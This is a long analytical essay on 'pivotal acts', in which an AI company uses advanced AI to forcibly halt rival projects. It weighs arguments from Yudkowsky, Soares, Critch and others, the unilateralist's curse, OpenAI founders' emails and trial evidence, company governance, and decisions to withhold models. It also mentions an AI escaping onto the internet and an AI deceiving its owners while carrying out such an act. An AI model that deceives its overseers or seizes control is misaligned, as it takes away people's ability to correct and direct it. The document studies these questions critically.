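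Yudkowsky thinks no action is both gentle enough to be safe and strong enough to work. People can't stop every dangerous project without advanced AI, because other people of similar ability oppose them. The group would therefore need an AI that can do things its staff could not work out how to do, and such an AI is itself dangerous. A weaker system might improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments online, but a careless competitor could still destroy the world six months later. He also expects every action that would work to remain politically unacceptable.

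This is a good argument against relying on any one modest action, but it doesn't rule out many modest actions that work together. One critic objected that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic interventions. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that AI is too new for general lessons about complex systems to settle the matter. He thought plans without a decisive event seem hopeful mainly because nobody has had to work out the details. The critic answered that a dramatic intervention might occasionally prevent a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, but most of the plant's safety comes from layers of defence that stop small failures from spreading.

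### Soares on deciding for everyone

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, has answered the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but since none exists, the job falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe.

He agrees that this group must not decide how the future should go. It should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any modern society, company or nation to fix its morals permanently, just as it would have been for the ancient Romans. Once the danger was over, humanity could take as long as it needed to decide.

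Soares was confident that the people involved would hand over power. The serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to avoid imposing their own views, and he thought that anyone competent enough to solve alignment would probably also see why this mattered. This is weak evidence about what a company would do, because its executives or largest shareholders might control the AI even if its researchers have these values. The commitment problem from the previous section also applies, since once the act had succeeded, nobody could force the group to keep its promise.

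### Critch's case against the intention

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning a forcible shutdown does harm long before anyone carries it out. He had heard the argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to accept it.

His first concern is the plan's effect on the institution that holds it. The institution has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the team grows and its staff changes, members start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them, which makes rash decisions more likely. In a later post, Critch added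 that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees willing to attack other companies might one day take the AI and use it against their own company.

The plan also frightens other developers. People change jobs and talk, so these developers will learn that one company is willing to invade their property, and they may fear for their physical safety. They then race harder and take more risks. In the two-firm game, this is like lowering each rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will restrain itself.

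Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project would probably appear if the world let all projects continue, but he rejects the conclusion that a company should therefore use force. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will probably develop abilities that influential outsiders had not believed possible. The company can demonstrate these abilities to them, and they can then help regulate the technology, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

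He does want humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers building that capability. An AI that plans or carries out an invasion of other people's property might also be deceiving its owners, which makes a risky operation more dangerous.

### Many acts instead of one

Two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) distinguished the result from the way people reach it. Critch argued that humanity may need a drastic change of direction, but that no single institution has to impose it. His example was a far more secure internet combined with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Building all this would be a pivotal act if one company did it alone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed or installed part of it. He thought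 a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because it would not keep alarming people. He did not predict that a process would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to run the network, monitor computers everywhere and deal with countries that refused. He asked what violence Critch expected those countries to suffer. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying chips to be frank that such things are scary.

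The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that evidence would persuade governments. The world has not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, despite alarming demonstrations and many proposed rules. He thought AI would be harder to restrict, because everyone understands the danger of a plague and, unlike AI, gain-of-function research makes nobody rich. Another reader thought governments might take AI more seriously because it could threaten their own power.

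Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. Critch objected that Wentworth was ignoring the preparations for the act, which would themselves frighten other labs. Wentworth replied that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. Neither offered a calculation, and "several orders of magnitude" is a large claim about two plans that nobody has tried.

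A third commenter suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who happened to gain the ability should use it. Good people would not need to race one another, since each would be happy for any of the others to act. This works only if those involved agree about who is good, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese government do not.

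Critch's prediction that new capabilities would win over outsiders has partly come true in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs in a letter to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

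The companies have also said what kind of action they would accept. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

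None of this is binding, and Wentworth's doubt was about binding action. Even the July statement, which Clark reproduces, says that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk starting one alone. The third premise therefore looks weaker than it did in 2022, though it could still turn out to be true.

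### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several companies could each carry out a pivotal act, and all of them want only what is best for humanity. The one that acts will be the one with the most favourable opinion of the act, which is likely to be too favourable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how quickly this problem grows with the number of companies. If each has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and N companies judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

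1 − (1 − p)^N

In their example, the act's true value is −1, so nobody should do it. Each company's estimate of that value is off by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so a single company has a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. The table compares companies that act on their own judgement with companies that obey a majority vote.

| Companies able to act | Chance that at least one acts alone | Chance that a majority approves |
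|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | Under 1% |

These companies have no selfish motives, but a real company would gain a monopoly by shutting down its competitors, which might bias its judgement. If each estimate were too high by 0.5 on average, the chance that at least one of five companies would act alone would rise from 58% to 84%.

In practice, AI companies' errors are not independent either, because the companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. Shared errors make it less likely that one company's judgment will differ sharply from the rest, but they also make a vote less useful. If only one company is far enough ahead to act, the curse does not arise, though that company may still be wrong.

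Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a company that cannot consult the others should demand stronger evidence before acting. If the act is as likely to be good as bad, a company on its own should act whenever it estimates the act's value to be above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two companies and to 1 for each of four. Companies can also defer to existing laws or hold a vote. A vote among AI companies alone would leave out almost everyone the act would affect, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be moral reasons to include them.

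One of its examples closely resembles the case of a company that fears a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

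Acting alone has sometimes turned out well, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Also, unlike a pivotal act, a leak leaves other people able to decide what to do about it.

The same mathematics counts against agreements that need everyone's consent. If five parties must all approve a pause worth +1, and each makes the same kind of random error, at least one will block it 58% of the time. This somewhat supports the premise that agreement will not come in time, but it is also a reason to design agreements that can survive one refusal. A majority vote among the same five parties would wrongly reject the pause only 3% of the time.

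### One ruler or many powerful AIs

A successful pivotal act might leave one group in charge of superintelligence. In 2026, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated whether that would be worse than spreading such power widely. Both assumed the AI would obey its owners, and both would have preferred not to build it.

Herd makes his full case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He argues that rulers have caused most suffering through greed, ignorance and fear of losing power. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, well informed and able to make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm and would become better over decades of security. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%.

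He is more worried about wide distribution. If many people had AI that could invent weapons or build better AI, the most ruthless might gain by striking first. Defenders would have to counter every new weapon. Stopping people from making such weapons would require monitoring everyone closely, and whoever did the monitoring would hold the concentrated power that distribution was meant to avoid.

cousin_it replied that people have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. An AI-assisted ruler would not need to exploit anyone's labour, but the early United States did not need Native Americans either. The ruler might impose a religion or ideology on everyone, or choose an AI that never disagreed. India suffered regular famines under British rule, and cousin_it credits independence with ending them. As for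 new weapons, other people's AIs would also improve, so a virus made in one basement could meet a cure from another.

Herd and cousin_it each argue more convincingly that the other's preferred arrangement is dangerous than that their own is safe. Herd's percentages are his own judgement, and he offers no comparable figure for wide distribution. His argument also applies to a ruler whose power is already secure, whereas a company attempting a pivotal act would first have to win that power, and Herd warns that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. cousin_it's confidence in defence is equally hard to test, because a single weapon with no defence could prove it wrong.

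Some arrangements fall between the two. One commenter pointed out that AI companies already sell access to very many people while restricting dangerous uses. A superintelligence could work similarly, with restrictions set more democratically and safeguards to stop anyone, including the company that built it, from seizing it. Herd also thinks a small group would be safer than one person, and that democratic direction of the group would be much better still.

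### What a company would have to believe

A company's leaders could accept every premise about the danger and still be wrong to act, because their own AI might cause the catastrophe. Let s be the chance that the AI does what they tell it to during the act, and r the chance of catastrophe if they do not act. Suppose that the act always works if the AI obeys, and that a disobedient AI always causes a catastrophe. Acting then reduces the danger only when:

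s > 1 − r

Leaders need less confidence in their AI the more likely they think catastrophe is. They need 90% confidence if they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but only 5% if they put it at 95%. This is why Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is close to certain, writes that he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Most executives of AI companies are far more optimistic, so they would need far more confidence in their own systems.

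The right value of r is the risk under the best alternative, which may be much better than doing nothing. If a company could lower the risk from 30% to 20% by showing its evidence to governments, the confidence it needs rises from 70% to 80%.

The act might also fail even if the AI obeys. A company might be 90% sure of its AI, expect the act to work half the time, and put the risk of waiting at 30%. If a failed attempt left the world no worse off, acting would lower the total risk to 23.5%. Critch's point about fear can reverse the decision. If a failed attempt frightened rivals into racing harder, so that the risk afterward was 50%, the total would be 32.5% and the company should not act.

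Measuring s would be very hard. A company can safely test its AI only where a failure would be survivable, and Yudkowsky argues that some dangerous behaviour will first appear in more powerful systems. If he is right, no company could know that it had met even his low standard. If AI turns out to be easy to control, rivals will probably manage it too, and there is less reason to stop them. The argument is strongest at intermediate difficulty, where careful developers succeed, careless ones fail, and the leader can tell which kind it is.

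The premises call for more than a single action, though not for permanent control. A sceptical reader of Critch's post argued that if a company destroyed the world's AI chips, governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. The company would have to defeat their armed forces and then govern, or persuade the governments to cooperate. A defender of the idea agreed that destroying the chips would not be pivotal unless something prevented their replacement. The company would therefore have to keep enforcing its ban until somebody made AI safe or took over enforcement, and the company would judge when that had happened.

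The premises don't require the actor to be a company. A government, or a group of governments and companies, would do equally well if it could stop every dangerous project in time, though a state with that power would bring other dangers. Soares wrote that if people do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. A company that sincerely accepted the argument should therefore be willing to give its technology and evidence to a trustworthy public body, and to let that body close the company's business along with everyone else's.

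## What founders' documents show about their aims

Leaders who believe somebody must stop dangerous AI can disagree about who should have the power to do it. Some would leave it to a public body, while others would trust only themselves. Several founders of AI companies have written about what they want and whom they fear, sometimes in private emails that later became evidence in a lawsuit.

### How much more power is worth

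A hypothetical founder with $10 billion can take a gamble that has probability p of success. Success would increase the founder's resources a thousandfold, to $10 trillion, while failure would reduce them to a hundredth, or $100 million.

Economists often assume that the value of money for personal use is logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase is worth as much as the one before. On this scale, success takes the founder three steps up and failure takes the founder two steps down. The gamble is worth taking when:

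3p ≥ 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 40%

A founder who values resources linearly counts every extra dollar the same. If the present fortune is worth 1, success is worth 1,000 and failure is worth 0.01. The gamble is then worth taking when:

1,000p + 0.01(1 − p) ≥ 1, which means p ≥ about 0.1%

A founder who values money logarithmically needs a chance of success 400 times as high as one who values it linearly, even though the sums at stake are the same. Linear value suits someone who wants to cure diseases, settle planets or decide how future people will live, since a second planet may be worth as much to them as the first.

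However, founders who care only about how the future turns out do not need to run it themselves, so whether they should seek control depends partly on what they expect other people to do with the future. Suppose a founder thinks that a future under his own control would be worth 100, and that a failed attempt to get control would leave a future worth 0. If he thinks other people would otherwise produce a future worth 90, he should make the attempt only with at least a 90% chance of success. If he thinks they would produce one worth 10, a 10% chance is enough.

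### Starting OpenAI to keep Google from winning

OpenAI began as a proposal to develop AI before Google did. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, and said the project would comply with all regulation and actively support it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from court records.

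A month later, Altman proposed that the first general AI empower individuals, because a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. He also proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk agreed to everything. Both emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages the two sides have released. Altman evidently saw no conflict between spreading AI widely and having five people settle the difficult questions, though those are the questions that would matter in a crisis.

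In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his later testimony that OpenAI came about essentially because of a conversation with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. That is Musk's version of a private conversation, but his emails show that he was already afraid of Google long before his lawsuit.

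The private messages also qualify OpenAI's early reputation for openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote to the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a *Wired* article that did not mention recruitment but did allow for keeping dangerous technology private, so the founders did not hide that possibility.

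### The 2017 dispute over who would be in charge

In April 2016, Musk wrote that he and the other founders had created OpenAI so that the power of AI would be widely distributed, not controlled by any one company or person. Less than a year and a half later, he was negotiating for control of OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders had feared one dominant lab, but the price of computing power led them to plan to run one themselves. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was far more than a charity could hope to raise. In a memo, he recommended that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. He thought that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI would be created. The founders did not necessarily plan to keep running such a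 lab. Brockman wrote the same month that a for-profit company should eventually give way to a government project, though he put question marks in place of a date.

OpenAI (2024) published these messages with its own account of the negotiations. It says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, described him in a text message as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50–60%. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

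If the account of that call is accurate, the value Musk placed on money was neither logarithmic nor linear in the amount. A person whose goal has a fixed price will be willing to gamble until they can afford it. Someone who wants only the city would prefer a 5% chance of $80 billion to a guaranteed $8 billion, which is too little to build it, even though the gamble pays only $4 billion on average. Once he had the $80 billion, he would have no reason to gamble for more, though founders can find new goals after reaching old ones.

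Musk's own email of September 2017 is milder than OpenAI's summary of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He wanted the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, where he would have a quarter of the influence, and added that if everyone else they had asked to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But the proposed rules would have let him keep control for as long as he chose. Musk would appoint four directors and the other founders three, and a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

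On 20 September, after nearly accepting the terms, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, could create an AGI dictatorship. They therefore opposed any arrangement under which, they told him, "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

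Musk had apparently told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave OpenAI was their greatest protection. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. Their objection is an early form of the argument that employees lose leverage as AI replaces them, although Sutskever and Brockman were thinking more about the company's momentum than about automation.

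They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions and had thought their shares were good enough. Commercial motives usually give a company reason to sell its technology instead of seeking control, but here they nearly led two people to give someone else control without an argument.

Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without dramatic action, and according to OpenAI, he wanted to merge it into Tesla. He left the board the next month. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its methods and funding changed dramatically.

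OpenAI's success does not strictly refute Musk's 2018 prediction, because the company did change dramatically, creating a for-profit arm and taking billions from Microsoft. But someone so certain that a rival will win has a very strong incentive to act first, and Musk had far too little information in 2018 to be that certain.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million from him for a charity and then turned it into a business that enriched them and their investors. He said Altman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyers answered that the gifts came with no conditions, that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own firm, xAI.

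The three-week trial produced some support for both sides' central claims. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had promised to give up control after the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also recalled the others asking Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answering that maybe he should pass it to his children. According to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control. Altman and Brockman were both defendants, but their 2017 emails describe the same dispute.

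The best evidence for Musk came from Brockman's private journal. Local News Matters quotes an entry predicting "a very nasty fight" over a for-profit conversion. Brockman added that Musk could correctly say that the others had not been honest with him about still wanting the conversion, but without him. The judge cited this material in January when she refused to decide the case without a trial. Musk's lawyer also questioned Brockman about a $30 billion fortune, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's founders simply wanted to keep AGI out of one man's hands.

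Former OpenAI directors testified that they had dismissed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had asked him much the same questions they asked Musk, including why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals. Altman told the court that he had no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. His small stake suggests that personal wealth was not his main reason for staying in charge, but it does not show what the main reason was.

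On 18 May 2026, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. According to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), the verdict did not address whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

### How far to trust a stated aim

Founders' emails are good evidence of what they feared and what terms they asked for, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a decisive strategic advantage. In July 2017, OpenAI had 55 employees and was training software to play a video game, so nobody on either side of the argument had real power over the world to give up.

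Some evidence is still more informative than other evidence. Suppose outsiders see a 50% chance that a founder will give up control when the time comes. If 90% of founders who would give it up say beforehand that nobody should control AGI, and 80% of those who would keep it say the same, the statement raises the estimate only to 53%. Now suppose that 20% of founders who would give up control refuse to put a limit on their control in writing, compared with 80% of those who would keep it. A refusal then lowers the estimate from 50% to 20%.

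The percentages are invented, but they show why Altman's testimony about the unsigned contract would matter more than anything either man wrote about humanity. Still, the contract could have gone unsigned for other reasons. Musk was supplying most of the money, and an investor may refuse such a contract simply to keep his bargaining position. The surviving emails are also an incomplete record, because lawyers and a company in a public quarrel chose many of them.

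### A promise to help a rival

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter in which it accepted a primary duty to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Brockman had written to Musk in January that it didn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a last-minute race.

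By making such a promise, OpenAI in effect claims to have no enmity, in the racing model's sense, toward a sufficiently careful rival. If every leading firm made the promise and meant it, none would need to cut corners to beat a careful competitor. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were careful enough, and people rarely think highly of a company they have spent years competing with.

The trigger could also fail when several firms are close together. If three rivals each had an independent 30% chance of success within two years, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would succeed, yet none would pass 50%. OpenAI would have no obligation to help any of them, even though the race would be at its most dangerous.

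OpenAI kept the charter when it reorganised in October 2025. It has never announced that a competitor has met the charter's conditions for assisting it, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google. No judge has decided whether OpenAI's founding promises bind it, because the court dismissed Musk's case on timing. For now, the promise to assist is a published intention that OpenAI can interpret for itself.

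### Amodei on companies like his own

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei included AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, ranking them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other autocracies with large data centres. He listed the companies' data centres, expertise and daily contact with users as sources of power.

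Amodei thought companies were less dangerous than states mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But it could still use its products to manipulate the enormous number of people who rely on them. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could prevent this, because it is designed to protect shareholders from abuses such as fraud. He suggested that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda for themselves.

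An executive who tells the public to watch companies like his own gives critics something to use against him, which makes the warning more believable than a promise to behave well. But the warning does Anthropic little harm while every competitor faces the same suspicion. Because Amodei ranks the Chinese government as the greater danger, the essay supports keeping Anthropic in the lead as well as restraining it. A founder could sincerely hold both views and, under pressure, act on the fear of China instead of restraining his company.

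### Who can overrule a founder

A founder's aims matter less if somebody else can stop the founder from acting on them. Many technology companies give founders and other insiders more votes per share than ordinary investors, typically 10 or even 20 votes to one. Fortune (2026) reports that companies tend to defend this as a way to let founders take a longer view, while critics say it makes them less accountable.

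| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Public purpose in its legal form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | An independent trust | Public benefit corporation |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | None |

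At SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, Musk now has the kind of control that his partners refused him in 2017. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes before the company's listing at 85.1%. Only holders of a special class of share can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and Fortune (2026) reported investors' complaint that he controls that class, so he would have to vote against himself to be removed. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to the company that his extra votes have no expiry date (CII, 2026). It wants such rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholder votes to extend them.

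Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members elect a majority of the company's directors and have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new stock cannot dilute this share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

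Dario Amodei therefore cannot rely on the founders' share alone, as Musk can rely on his, and the founders cannot by themselves appoint most of the board. But the trust's majority, four of the seven seats, is less secure than it sounds. One of those four seats was empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board just before the listing. The other directors were three from the trust, the two Amodeis and one investor representative. If the investors' director sided with the founders, the vote would be tied, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie in the founders' favor.

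The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that support would be easier to get once automation had shrunk the staff. Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees would focus on the right danger in any case. He describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank.

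The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the founders' vote. People who plan to give away most of their money but keep control are unlikely to want that control to fund personal spending. They may want to protect the company's mission from investors, as Anthropic would argue. Even so, they would be more tempted by the opening gamble than founders who wanted money for themselves, and their restraint would depend more on their opinion of everyone else.

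At OpenAI, a nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of the business. Altman has no special voting shares, so he is formally the easiest of these leaders to dismiss. When the nonprofit's board dismissed him in 2023, the staff brought him back within five days. A leader whose employees would leave too may have as much practical protection as one with a majority of the votes, at least until the company can manage without those employees.

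Public-benefit status limits founders least. Directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. If a founder who controlled the votes claimed to be acting for humanity, the public could not sue him for breaching that duty.

### Karpf's objection to good intentions

Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, which is more than he grants Altman or Musk, but he objects to letting Amodei set the pace for the whole industry. He expects good intentions to weaken in predictable ways. He observes that every part of Amodei's plan for slowing down would benefit Anthropic, and thinks Anthropic would revise the plan whenever it got in the company's way. Karpf writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

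The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. A leader who sincerely believed that only a company at the front could influence the others would also want investors' money, so the decision fits both real concern and ordinary ambition. But Karpf's argument about who should decide does not depend on Amodei being insincere. A sincere founder who overrates his own judgement could do as much damage as a cynical one, and might be harder to dissuade.

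Karpf is most specific about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the companies' engineers, they would eventually apply for engineering jobs. If the companies' investors matched the engineers' salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before the energy company collapsed.

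A government could remove much of this conflict by making evaluators compulsory and paying them from an industry levy. Under a voluntary scheme, Anthropic could withdraw their access at any time, including just after they found something it did not want reported.

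## What leading AI companies have done with their advantage

A company that holds back a finished model usually gives up sales, so its conduct is better evidence of its aims than anything its founders have written. But a company may hold a model back for at least three reasons, each of which should leave different evidence: it may think the model is dangerous, lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants it, or want to keep using something its rivals don't have.

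| | Safety | Shortage of computing power | Keeping an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access first | People who can reduce the danger, even at rival firms | Whoever pays most | Buyers who don't compete with the company |
| How long the delay lasts | Until safeguards work | Until more chips arrive or the model gets cheaper to run | Until a rival has something as good |
| Use inside the company | Cautious, if the model is hard to control | Rationed, as staff and customers need the same chips | Heavy, especially for AI research |
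| What the company discloses | The danger and the safeguards | The shortage | Perhaps test scores, but not methods |

The reasons can overlap. A company short of chips still chooses how many to keep for its own research, as in the economic models, so the shortage results partly from its own choice. A company that wants to keep an advantage isn't necessarily seeking control, since most firms with trade secrets only want to make more money. A government order can also take a model off the market regardless of what the company wants.

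### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how OpenAI released increasingly large versions from May, then the full model in November after the feared harms had not appeared.

A shortage of computing power cannot explain why OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, because people who downloaded it would run it on their own machines. OpenAI was not protecting much of an advantage either. The engineer Chip Huyen pointed out at the time that others could easily replicate the work, and OpenAI gave the whole model away after nine months. Concern about safety is the best explanation, although some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and a company might well want both safety and publicity.

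OpenAI had little revenue to protect when it was deciding how to release GPT-2 in 2019, so the case is a poor guide to what companies do when billions of dollars depend on such a decision. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an interface it controlled.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners so they could find and fix security flaws. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by the previous model, Opus 4.6.

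The choice of partners supports the safety explanation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon make models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic gave them access because they run software that attackers would target. OpenAI was not on the list, though the developer Simon Willison said he wished it had been. The access was for security work, so it gave Anthropic's rivals limited help in building better models.

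Withholding Mythos Preview also cost Anthropic less because it had another strong model to sell. The same month, the company released Opus 4.7, which beat OpenAI's and Google's current models on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Selling one of the best models available while keeping a better one back is how a leader protecting its advantage would behave.

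Anthropic's later release counts against that reading. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, the company released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored four points above the next-best model, Opus 4.8, on an independent index. Opus 4.8 was also Anthropic's, so the company already held first place and did not need to release a better model to stay there.

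It also cut the price. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $125 per million tokens (fragments of text) that Mythos Preview produced. Fable 5 was priced at $50, 60% less. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, which implies a drop of only about 35% over the two months between the models. A company exploiting its lack of equal competitors would have had reason to keep the price high.

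Computing power limited one part of the release. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. Anthropic said this openly, as one would expect of a company with a real shortage. It still reserves Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and its successors for approved users.

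### Secret limits on building AI

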